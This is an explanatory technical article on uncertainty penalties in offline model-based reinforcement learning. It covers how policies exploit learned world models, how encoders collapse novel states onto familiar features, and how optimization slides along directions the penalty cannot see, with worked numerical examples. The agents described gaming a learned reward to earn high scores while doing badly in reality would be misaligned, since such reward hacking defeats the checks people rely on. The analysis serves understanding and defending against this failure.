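# Feature collapse and the failure of learned uncertainty penalties under policy optimization

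## What is an uncertainty penalty, and what must it get right?

In reinforcement learning, an uncertainty penalty is an amount that a training algorithm subtracts from the reward wherever a learned model of the environment may be wrong. It matters most when the algorithm must learn from a fixed set of recorded data, because nothing else corrects the model's mistakes. Many penalties measure how unfamiliar a state is using a neural network's internal representation of it rather than the state itself. That representation can make an unfamiliar state look familiar, a failure called feature collapse, and the penalty then falls to almost zero.

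A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action $a$ in a state $s$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its return, the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Offline reinforcement learning does this from a fixed dataset, without new interaction with the environment. One approach fits a dynamics model (or world model) to the data, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then trains the policy on rollouts, which are imagined trajectories inside that model. The policy can therefore try behavior that the dataset does not contain, which is both the advantage and the danger of this approach.

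### Why the policy ends up where the model is wrong

A dynamics model is accurate roughly where it had training data. Elsewhere, it overvalues some actions and undervalues others. Optimization moves the policy towards the overvalued actions and away from the undervalued ones, so the errors that still affect the finished policy are mostly overestimates. This is usually called model exploitation. For example, if ten plans are equally good and a random error is added to the predicted return of each, the plan with the highest prediction will almost always be one whose error was positive.

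*World Models* (2018) describes an early case, in which an agent learned to play a scene from the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of it. The agent must dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. In early runs, it found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing or made half-formed fireballs vanish, which no move can do in the real game. The gap between model and game was clearest at the lowest randomness setting, where the model's monsters fail to shoot whatever the agent does. Policies trained there averaged 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, compared with 210 for a policy that acts at random. Adding randomness to the model helped a good deal, and at the best setting policies averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. But added randomness makes the model harder everywhere, not just where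 the model is wrong.

Better models would shrink the problem but not remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal, where one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that some reversal exists among the policies available to an ordinary learner, unless the model and environment give the same ordering of all policies or one of them gives every policy the same score. The reversal may be tiny, and training may never reach it. The paper also gives an upper bound on its size, which grows quickly with the planning horizon. If the model's transition probabilities are off by at most $\delta$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rough version of the bound allows a reversal of about $100\delta$ at a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $10{,}000\delta$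 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### The penalized reward and its guarantee

The penalty changes the reward on which the policy trains:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r(s,a)$ is the reward that the model predicts for action $a$ in state $s$, and $u(s,a)$ estimates how far that prediction may be wrong. The coefficient $\lambda > 0$ sets how heavily the possible error counts against the predicted reward, and $\tilde r(s,a)$ is the penalized reward. A policy may still take actions where $u(s,a)$ is large if the predicted reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

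$u$ should mainly capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. A model can predict the odds of a fair coin perfectly, so the coin's randomness is no reason to distrust the model. However, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that earlier work has variously interpreted the penalty as aleatoric, epistemic or both.

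The standard analysis comes from *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimization; Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). The return of a policy $\pi$ inside the model differs from its true return $\eta(\pi)$. This difference accumulates step by step, because at each visited pair $(s,a)$ the model sends the agent to a somewhat different next state than the environment would, and that state may be worth more or less. Computing the difference in value at each pair requires knowing the environment, but the difference is at most $c \cdot d(s,a)$, where $d(s,a)$ is a distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions and $c$ is a constant that reflects how large values can get. With rewards of size at most $r_{\max}$ and total variation as the distance, $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

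The condition follows directly. Yu and colleagues call $u$ an admissible error estimator if

$$d(s,a) \le u(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a.$$

In words, $u$ must be an upper bound on the model's error. If it is, and if $\lambda = \gamma c$, then the penalized return of every policy is at most its true return, so a policy that looks good under the penalty is at least that good in reality. For the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes the penalized return, they prove

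$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \sup_\pi \{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\},$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ that $\pi$ runs up inside the model. The factor 2 is there because $\pi$ can lose twice: the model may understate its return by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty then takes off the same amount again. So $\hat\pi$ does nearly as well as any policy that keeps to places where $u$ is small. The policy that recorded the data is normally one of those, and training should therefore not leave the agent much worse off than the behaviour in its own logs.

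An enormous constant $u$ is admissible, but it makes the theorem's guarantee useless because every policy then has an enormous $\epsilon_u$. A useful $u$ must be above the error everywhere and still be close to zero on the data. If it is too large on the data, the agent passes over good policies and earns less return. Underestimating the error is worse, because the lower bound then fails for policies that go where $u$ is too small, and $\hat\pi$ may be one of them.

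For example, suppose rewards are at most 1 in size and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that $c = 100$ and $\lambda = 99$. If the model's error at one state is 0.1 but $u$ is 0.02, the error can inflate the apparent value of a single visit by up to 9.9, and the penalty subtracts only about 2. The remaining inflation can be worth nearly eight steps of maximum reward.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator they use in practice, the largest standard deviation that any network in a group of models predicts, lacks theoretical guarantees. They advise tuning $\lambda$ and making it larger if $u$ underestimates the error. This works when $u$ is too small by the same factor everywhere, since doubling $\lambda$ corrects a $u$ that is always half the error. But it doesn't help at a state where the error is large and $u$ is near zero, because the scaled penalty is still near zero. Newer methods still rely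 on the assumption that a scaled $u$ bounds the error. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the penalty to its largest possible value outside a trusted region, but its proof makes the same assumption inside the region.

### A penalty at work

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) show clearly what the penalty weight $\lambda$ does. They fitted a dynamics model to recordings of an expert walking controller for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained policies inside the model with different values of $\lambda$. Their $u$ was the variance among five networks' predictions. They then tested each policy on the real dynamics.

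| Penalty weight | Inside the model | On the real dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda \le 0.5$ | High reward, from exploiting the model's errors | Collisions, unstable gait or no walking at all |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | Reward rises steadily, uncertainty stays under control | Walks; performance carries over |
| $\lambda \ge 2.0$ | Policy keeps to low-uncertainty states | Stands in place or makes small, ineffective movements |

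The value 1.0 is specific to this setup because it depends on the units of $u$ and of the reward. Li and colleagues say the weight may need adjusting for each task. The comparison that favored 1.0 also relies on tests outside the model, which someone working strictly offline does not have.

The same study offers some evidence on $u$ itself. Li and colleagues compared rollouts with true trajectories and found that the variance rose with the prediction error. This is encouraging, but a correlation is not enough for admissibility, because $u$ has to stay above the error at the states the policy later selects.

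Good benchmark scores also do not settle whether $u$ works as intended. MOPO's results were mixed. On a simulated task in which a four-legged body had to run at a 30-degree angle, using data only from straight running, it averaged a return of 2,530.9, against 13.6 for the unpenalized method it builds on. On one standard dataset of a hopping robot, it scored 23.7, against 56.0 for the unpenalized method. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones, which reduced both model error and the penalties to zero. Performance collapsed in most environments, although it should have been at its best without model error.

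Their explanation is that these methods cut rollouts short, so some states appear only at the last step. Training uses the estimated values of those states but never corrects them, and the overestimates spread. If they are right, penalties on the standard benchmark have mostly been suppressing that problem rather than model error. The ANYmal result seems less likely to have this problem because Li and colleagues used 100-step rollouts and a different learning algorithm, but their experiment does not rule it out. Either way, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that $u$ bounds model error.

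### Scoring novelty on features

When a state is a short list of sensor readings, we can base $u$ directly on the state's distance from the recorded states. This fails for camera images, because shifting an image by one pixel changes almost every entry without changing anything important. Most systems therefore work on a learned summary, produced by an encoder. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$. The entries of this vector are the input's features, and the space of such vectors is the feature space. In the Doom experiment, the encoder reduced each frame to 64 numbers, which did not reliably preserve the number of monsters in the room.

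The simplest score on features is a distance. Store the features of all training inputs $x_i$ and take

$$u(x) = \min_i \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert,$$

or the average distance to the nearest few. (For a dynamics model, $x$ is the state together with the action.)

Storing all the training features takes a lot of memory. An alternative is to fit a probability density $p$ to them and score a new input $x$ by $-\log p(f(x))$, which is high where training features are rare. If $p$ is a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score is, up to constants, $(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$, where $z = f(x)$. This is the squared distance from the mean, measured in each direction relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. A single Gaussian is crude because it can give a low score to a point in the empty space between two clusters of training features.

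The third score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with a variance, and whose predictions lean on nearby data points. A Gaussian process head is an output layer of this kind on top of an encoder. Its variance is small near training features and returns to a fixed prior value far from them. With one noise-free training feature, a prior variance of 1 and the usual bell-shaped similarity function of width $\ell$, the variance at distance $D$ is

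$$\sigma^2(D) = 1 - e^{-D^2/\ell^2},$$

which is 0 at the training feature, about 0.63 at one width and about 0.98 at two. Early systems modelled the dynamics themselves as a Gaussian process, and Li and colleagues note that this used data efficiently but scaled badly to high-dimensional problems. Putting the process on a compact feature vector is one way round that. Note that the variance levels off, whereas the model's error need not. More generally, a distance, a log-density and a variance are not errors, and anyone who uses one of them as $u$ is betting that the error grows no faster than the scaled score.

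The common alternative is to train several models on the same task, from different starting points or different samples of the data, and use the spread of their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, as $u$. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes this as the existing practice in model-based offline methods. However, the models may share an encoder, as the five networks in the ANYmal study do, and then two inputs with the same features get the same disagreement.

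The same estimates also help decide when a system should defer to a person. In a closely related use, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses $u$ to choose which imagined rollouts people judge for realism.

Distance, density and Gaussian process variance all depend on the input only through $f(x)$. If a novel input has the same features as a training input, its distance to the training features is zero, and its density and variance are the same as those of the training input, which the head has already fitted. This is true however large the model's error is at the novel input. These measures can bound the error only if the encoder gives novel inputs novel features.

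## What is feature collapse, and why does training produce it?

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs, in particular novel and familiar ones, to nearly the same features. Novel inputs, often called "out-of-distribution" in the literature, are those unlike the training data. Collapse affects the prediction as well as the penalty, because the layers that make the prediction also use only the features. They therefore give the novel input about the same prediction as the familiar one, whether or not that prediction is correct for the novel input.

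The term "feature collapse" comes from image classification. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) used it to describe a network mapping out-of-distribution data onto the features of in-distribution data. The paper's method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), keeps a reference point, or centroid, for each class in feature space. It predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty. Training moves the features of each image towards its own class's centroid and away from the others. It doesn't determine where other kinds of image end up, and some may land on a centroid. DUQ therefore adds a gradient penalty, a training term that keeps the output's rate of change with respect to the input near a fixed value.

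Most of the same group then applied the idea to deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process head on an encoder and trains the two together. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) attributed the unreliable uncertainty estimates of earlier versions to feature collapse and proposed a constraint on the encoder. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) described feature collapse as an encoder placing all the data on a low-dimensional surface. This second usage refers to the training points, not to novel inputs. The difference matters below because the best-known theoretical argument concerns only training points.

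### Collapse in two dimensions

A figure in the 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrates the problem. The training data form two round clusters in a plane, one for each class. A grid of unrelated points surrounds them, and one of these points is marked with a star. An encoder trained without constraints flattens the plane to a line, which puts the starred point on top of one class's data even though it was originally far from both clusters. A second encoder, trained with a constraint, roughly preserves the relative distances between points.

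If the clusters are centered at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the encoder keeps only the horizontal coordinate, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the two classes are still perfectly separable. But a point at $(3, 50)$ now has the feature 3, the same as the center of the right-hand cluster, even though the two are 50 apart in the plane. A Gaussian process on the plane would give this point nearly the full prior variance, while one on the features gives it the same variance as the cluster center. A penalty based on the feature-space variance is therefore no larger at this point than at the center.

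In this example, the vertical direction lies in the null space of the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The null space contains the directions in which a small change to the input leaves the features unchanged to first order. A real encoder is nonlinear, so these directions can differ from one input to the next.

### Information the task does not need

One cause of collapse is that the training loss measures only the quality of the predictions. The DUQ paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues gives a small example. Each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of $x_1$, with a small chance of being flipped, so the best possible classifier ignores $x_2$. An encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps or drops $x_2$, and the outcome depends on the architecture and the details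 of training. Weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights, makes dropping $x_2$ more likely. If the encoder drops $x_2$, the input $(1, 1000)$ has the same features as $(1, 0)$, even though $(1, 1000)$ is far from every training point.

Encoders discard information that a person would consider essential, as well as irrelevant information. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using an invertible network. Every output of such a network corresponds to exactly one input, so one can run it backwards. Its final vector has as many entries as the image. Some of these entries are the logits $z_s$, one score per class, which the network uses to compute its class probabilities. It does not use the remaining entries, $z_n$, for classification.

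They took $z_s$ from one image and $\tilde z_n$ from another, and ran the network $F$ backwards to get a new image:

$$x_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

They did this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The new image looked like the one that supplied $\tilde z_n$, but its logits were exactly those of the other image. They could combine almost any visible content with almost any prediction. The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. They also got approximately the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that is not invertible, by searching for an image whose logits matched a target.

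Only the logits stayed fixed, although their abstract describes the hidden activations as unchanged. An invertible network's full final vector must differ whenever the images differ. A novelty score computed on the logits would therefore miss these images, but one computed on the full vector could still detect them. The features that a penalty uses usually keep more information than the logits but less than the full vector, because most encoders reduce the number of dimensions.

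Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. Let $I(y; x)$ be the mutual information between the label $y$ and the image $x$, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Because the network is invertible, it loses no information overall, and

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s).$$

Minimizing cross-entropy raises the first term on the right. Once the logits determine the label on the training data, the second term is zero. $z_n$ may still hold plenty of evidence about the class, but that evidence is redundant, so moving it into the logits would not lower the loss. In their experiment, a separate classifier using $z_n$ alone predicted the labels better than the logits did.

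They also tested what happens when the evidence stops being redundant. They added one pixel to each training digit, and its position revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training set but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel, even though the digits were as legible as before. In another version, the background texture revealed the class. When they paired textures with test digits at random, the error rate was 87.8%, barely better than the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes.

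These experiments show that many different inputs produce the same outputs and that one can find such inputs on purpose, but they don't measure how often a new photograph, taken at random, would be such an input.

The same reasoning applies to a dynamics model, whose loss is its error in predicting the next state and the reward. Suppose a warehouse robot's logs all come from dry floors, and its encoder learns to predict the robot's position. The shine on the floor never helps with that prediction, so the encoder can drop it. A wet floor then has the same features as a dry one, and the model predicts normal grip. Training the encoder to reproduce the whole image would push it to keep more detail, but this isn't a reliable fix. The Doom encoder described earlier learned this way and still lost track of the monsters.

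### The log-determinant in deep kernel learning

So far, the loss merely permits collapse. In deep kernel learning, the training objective can also push towards it. The Gaussian process uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two feature vectors. For $N$ training points, the similarities form an $N \times N$ matrix $K$. Training adjusts the encoder and the kernel together to maximize the log marginal likelihood, which is the log-probability of the training targets $y$ averaged over all the functions that the Gaussian process allows:

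$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log|K + \sigma^2 I| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets, $I$ is the identity matrix and the bars denote a determinant. The second term measures how well the model fits the data. The first term is a complexity penalty, which people usually expect to prevent overfitting.

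Ober and colleagues prove that the second term ends up at the same value whatever the encoder does. Nearly all kernels have an adjustable overall scale $s$, so we can write $K = s\hat K$ and $\sigma^2 = s\hat\sigma^2$. Let $A = \hat K + \hat\sigma^2 I$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s = y^\top A^{-1} y / N$, and substituting this back makes the data-fit term exactly $-N/2$. Any difference between two trained encoders must then come from the complexity penalty:

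$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log|K + \sigma^2 I| = \tfrac{N}{2}\log s + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|A|.$$

They argue that reducing $s$ much would damage the fit, so the main way to raise the likelihood is to reduce $|A|$.

With two training points, we can see what reduces $|A|$. Let $\rho$ be the similarity of their features, which is near 0 if they are far apart and 1 if they coincide. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\hat\sigma^2 & \rho \\ \rho & 1+\hat\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |A| = (1+\hat\sigma^2)^2 - \rho^2.$$

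As the features move together, the two rows become nearly collinear and the determinant falls. With $\hat\sigma^2 = 0.01$, it falls from 1.02 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.02 at $\rho = 1$. If the noise also goes to zero, the determinant goes to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues used this to prove informally that the likelihood has no upper limit if the encoder can move training points arbitrarily close together.

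Wilson and Hu, who helped introduce deep kernel learning, and their colleagues object in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) that this argument treats $s$ as fixed. The best value of $s$ is $y^\top A^{-1} y / N$, which depends on both the encoder and the targets. So the term $\tfrac{N}{2}\log s$ still measures data fit, and it can rise when the determinant falls.

We can use the two-point case to check which claim is right. If both targets are 1, the best scale is $s = 1/(1+\hat\sigma^2+\rho)$. If one target is 1 and the other is $-1$, the best scale is $s = 1/(1+\hat\sigma^2-\rho)$, which becomes very large as the features merge. The table gives the determinant term alone and then the full penalty, again with $\hat\sigma^2 = 0.01$, and training favors lower values.

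| Similarity $\rho$ | $\tfrac12\log\lvert A\rvert$ alone | Full penalty, equal targets | Full penalty, opposite targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.78 | −1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1 | −1.95 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

The objective rewards collapse, at least among training points that share a target. Merging two points with equal targets improves the objective by more than the fall in the determinant alone would. Wilson and colleagues are right that the targets matter, since merging two points with opposite targets makes the objective worse even though the determinant falls.

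Experiments suggest the effect can go further. Ober and colleagues trained a deep kernel on a one-dimensional regression problem with 200 points. The data-fit term settled near $-100$, as their result predicts. The learned kernel gave a similarity of almost 1 between points across the whole range, even though their targets differed, and the fitted curve was jagged. Runs where the kernel gave lower similarities reached a lower likelihood. The same network fitted the data better with ordinary training, without the Gaussian process.

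Wilson and colleagues reply that the same argument would apply to a standard kernel, which could reduce the determinant by becoming very wide, and that this does not happen in practice. This reply seems less persuasive because an encoder is more flexible than a standard kernel. Widening a kernel makes all the points more similar at once, including those that need different predictions. An encoder can move points individually, so it has many more ways to reduce the determinant while keeping the fit.

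The strength of the effect also depends on the training method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ober and colleagues first trained an encoder as an ordinary classifier and then continued with the deep kernel objective. Larger training batches made the result worse, lowering the average test log-likelihood from −1.13 with batches of 100 to −1.45 with batches of 500. When they froze the encoder after the first stage, the log-likelihood stayed close to −1.1. They conclude that the randomness of small batches protects against the objective's harmful effect. Freezing the encoder is also one of the training methods that Wilson and colleagues list.

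A larger gap in the argument is that the matrix $K$ contains only training points, so novel inputs don't appear directly in the objective. The abstract of the 2021 paper claims that the objective pushes "far-away" points onto the features of training points, but the proof shows only that it can push training points onto each other. The missing step is plausible, because an encoder that merges training points by flattening the directions in which they differ also merges any novel input that differs from them only in those directions, as in the two-cluster figure. But the proof doesn't rule out an encoder that merges its training points and still sends novel inputs somewhere else.

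Feature collapse, in the sense that matters for an uncertainty penalty, concerns where the encoder maps novel inputs. It is different from neural collapse, which is the tendency, late in a classifier's training, for the features of all training inputs in one class to converge to a single point. Neural collapse could make novel inputs easier to detect if their features landed between the class points. It becomes a problem if the encoder produces it by discarding the differences that would have set novel inputs apart.

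### Evidence from image classifiers

In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues studied two existing forms of deep kernel learning, SV-DKL and GPDNN, which differ mainly in how they approximate the Gaussian process. They trained each on CIFAR-10, with and without a constraint meant to make the encoder bi-Lipschitz, which means that it can neither shrink nor stretch distances by more than fixed factors. They then tested how well each model's uncertainty distinguished CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random SVHN image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance.

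| Method | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL's uncertainty was useless for recognizing house numbers as unfamiliar, yet the model classified CIFAR-10 images about as accurately as GPDNN did. Ordinary test accuracy therefore does not reveal this failure. The paper makes a similar point about the likelihood of held-out data, which is also measured only on familiar inputs.

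However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the architecture changed as well. The unconstrained encoder was VGG-19, a plain stack of layers. The constrained one was a wide residual network, whose layers add their input to their output and so tend to pass information through. The same paper reports an AUROC of 0.932 for an ordinary classifier built on the wide residual network, with neither the constraint nor a Gaussian process. That classifier used the same uncertainty score, the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. Most of the increase from 0.498 to 0.959 could therefore be due to the network rather than the constraint. The comparison lacks a test of deep kernel learning on an unconstrained wide residual network, which would separate the two effects.

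The DUQ paper offers a cleaner comparison because van Amersfoort and colleagues used the same ResNet-18 throughout. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 0.861 without their gradient penalty and 0.927 with it. Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than an ordinary classifier, which scored 0.906. They suspect that the wide variation among images within each CIFAR-10 class makes training more likely to collapse them onto the centroid. When they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the penalty made little difference. The AUROC was 0.948 without it and 0.955 at the best setting, and stronger penalties lowered it below 0.948.

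An AUROC does not show where the encoder puts its inputs, and a model could score badly for reasons other than feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) examines the features more directly, using a method called DDU that fits a probability density to them after training. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then computed the density for images of digits and of clothing. The two sets of densities overlapped in two plain networks, LeNet and VGG-16, as one would expect if the encoder had put clothing where it puts digits, but they separated in a constrained ResNet-18. Because the ResNet-18 differs from the plain networks in architecture as well as in the constraint, Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections alone may account for part of the benefit.

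There is good evidence that collapse happens in ordinary classifiers and can be severe. The evidence on how much collapse any particular constraint removes is weaker. In all of these tests, the researchers also chose the novel images in advance.

### When collapse does no harm

An encoder should ignore some differences. If the warehouse is repainted, every camera image changes, but the robot moves exactly as before. The encoder should map the repainted warehouse onto the old one, because the model's predictions are still correct there. The model error $d$ is close to zero, so a penalty $u$ close to zero is right under the admissibility condition $d(s,a) \le u(s,a)$. A low penalty on a novel state is an error only if the model is wrong at that state, as it is on the wet floor.

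The training data can't be used to determine whether a difference the network ignores is important. In their example with the irrelevant coordinate $x_2$, van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a value of 1,000 would deserve attention if $x_2$ were a medical measurement, but not if it were the temperature on a distant planet, even though the data would look the same in both cases. When designers know that a difference is irrelevant, they can build the network to ignore it, as they do for an object's position in an image when they use a convolutional network.

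Forcing the encoder to respond to everything also has drawbacks. DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2% with the gradient penalty. In policy optimization, an uncertainty penalty that rises with every change, even of paint color, makes the agent avoid states where its model works well. Image tests are also a limited guide to how well such penalties work. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct answer for a house number, so it is right to flag every one. But a dynamics model may be accurate in many states outside its training data, and AUROC for novelty detection would count some needless penalties as successes.

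## How does an optimizing policy come to use collapsed features?

A collapsed encoder leaves some novel states with almost no penalty, but this matters only if the policy visits them. Training moves the policy towards states with a high predicted reward and a low penalty, so the penalty itself affects which states the policy visits. In a novelty-detection test, by contrast, researchers choose the novel inputs before they see any scores.

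### The part of the gradient that meets no penalty

Let $s$ be the input to the encoder $f$, either a state or a state together with an action. A penalty computed on features has the form $u(s) = h(f(s))$, where $h$ is the distance, negative log-density or variance. The derivation below just applies the chain rule to the penalized reward and does not come from a published analysis. The gradient is

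$$\nabla \tilde r(s) = \nabla \hat r(s) - \lambda\, J(s)^\top \nabla h(f(s)),$$

where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian. The vector $\nabla h$ is the direction in feature space in which the penalty rises fastest, and $J^\top$ converts it into a direction in input space.

Now take a direction $v$ in the null space of $J$, so that $Jv = 0$. Along $v$, the penalized reward changes at the rate

$$v^\top \nabla \tilde r = v^\top \nabla \hat r - \lambda\,(Jv)^\top \nabla h = v^\top \nabla \hat r.$$

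The penalty has zero slope along the null-space direction $v$, and raising $\lambda$ or changing $h$ does not alter this. We can split $\nabla \hat r$ into a component in the null space and a component orthogonal to it, and the penalty can oppose only the orthogonal one. If the null-space component is not zero, $\hat r$ rises along either $v$ or $-v$, so the policy can increase predicted reward without increasing the penalty.

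Approximate collapse also weakens the penalty. Along a unit vector $v$, the penalty's slope is at most $\lambda \lVert Jv \rVert \lVert \nabla h \rVert$. If the encoder shrinks a direction a hundredfold, the slope along it is about a hundred times smaller too.

A policy cannot move the state directly. It chooses actions, and the dynamics model turns them into later states. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, write out the gradient for this case. With a feature-based penalty in their formula, the gradient with respect to an action $a_j$ is

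$$\sum_t \left(\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial a_j}\right)^{\!\top} \left[\nabla \hat r(s_t) - \lambda\, J(s_t)^\top \nabla h(f(s_t))\right].$$

The bracket is the same gradient as before. The factor in front of it measures how far the action moves each later state and in which direction, so a null-space direction matters only if some action moves the state along it. An encoder that reduces a 64-by-64 color image (12,288 numbers) to 64 features has a null space of at least 12,224 dimensions at every input, but nearly all of those directions are patterns of pixel noise that no robot could produce. The dangerous directions are the few that correspond to something the agent can do, such as driving onto the wet floor in the warehouse example.

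The problem does not depend on gradients. The framework of Yu and colleagues allows any reinforcement learning algorithm, including those that try actions in rollouts and reinforce the ones that score well. Two states with the same features have the same penalty, so any difference between their scores comes from the predicted reward. A hard cutoff would not help. MOReL, a related method, ends an imagined rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold, but a collapsed state's uncertainty never reaches it.

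### Traveling far without changing the features

The calculation above holds only for very small steps, because the null space of a nonlinear encoder's Jacobian changes from point to point. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to join many small steps into a long path. The method starts at some input, finds the null space of the Jacobian there, and takes a step of length $\epsilon$ inside it. It then finds the null space at the new point and steps again.

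Each step changes the features by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$, because the first-order change is zero. After $n$ steps, the path has length $n\epsilon$ and the features have changed by at most about $kn\epsilon^2$, where $k$ measures how sharply the encoder curves. For a fixed path length $C = n\epsilon$, this bound is $kC\epsilon$, which shorter steps can make as small as we like. For a path of length 10, a hundred steps of 0.1 change the features by up to $k$, and ten thousand steps of 0.001 change them by up to $0.01k$.

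Smith and colleagues say that this argument is less precise than their formal proof that no encoder with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz. The argument works only if the steps don't cancel each other out, which is sometimes unavoidable. For example, if the input is a point in a plane and the encoder keeps only its distance from the origin, the path runs around a circle and never gets further from its start than the circle's diameter. How far the input can move depends on the shape of the surface on which the features stay constant.

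Computing the null space of a large network at every step takes a lot of computation, so Smith and colleagues instead held only the distance between the current and original features constant. They drew a random step, removed the part that would change this distance, and repeated. The features drift slightly because the steps are not infinitely small. Even so, the search found pairs of clearly different images with nearly the same features, although such pairs seemed to be rare in natural image datasets.

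*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a similar method for classifiers. The method moves an image towards a chosen target image in steps, removing from each step the part that would change the classifier's loss. The image approaches the target while the classifier's confidence stays about the same. This is weaker evidence of collapse, because it is easier to keep one output constant than a whole feature vector.

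Policy training doesn't search deliberately in this way, but its updates can have a similar effect. If an update changes the features enough to raise the penalty, later updates tend to reverse that part of the change and keep the part that raised the predicted reward without raising the penalty.

### An example with two coordinates

In an invented example, a state has two coordinates, $(x, y)$. The data cover $x$ from 0 to 1, always with $y = 0$. The true reward is $x - y^2$, but the reward model has learned $x + 0.5y$. Both equal $x$ on the data, so the model fits perfectly and its error cannot be detected from the data. The penalty uses an encoder with one feature, $z = x + 0.01y$. The uncertainty $u$ is the distance from $z$ to $[0, 1]$, the range of the training features, and $\lambda = 5$.

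At $(0.5, 10)$, the feature is 0.6, which is inside the interval, so the penalty is 0. The predicted reward is 5.5 and the true reward is −99.5. If $y$ keeps rising while $x$ stays at 0.5, the penalty starts at $y = 50$. Beyond that point, each unit of $y$ adds 0.5 to the predicted reward and only $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$ to the penalty, so the penalized reward still rises by 0.45 per unit.

Raising $\lambda$ doesn't fix this. With $\lambda$ above 50, the penalty for moving straight up past $y = 50$ outweighs the gain, but the policy can move in a direction that isn't penalized. The encoder's Jacobian is $(1,\ 0.01)$, so its null space is the direction $(-0.01,\ 1)$. A policy that gives up 0.01 of $x$ for every unit of $y$ it gains doesn't change the feature, and its predicted reward rises by 0.49 per unit of $y$ whatever the value of $\lambda$.

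Ordinary gradient ascent follows this route. Inside the interval, both coordinates rise until $z = 1$. Just outside it, with $\lambda = 5$, the gradient is $(-4,\ 0.45)$, so the penalty pushes $x$ down while $y$ continues to rise, and the state slides along the line $z = 1$. If $x$ must stay between 0 and 1 and $y$ between 0 and 100, the state stops at $(0, 100)$. The predicted reward there is 50, the penalty is 0 and the true reward is −10,000.

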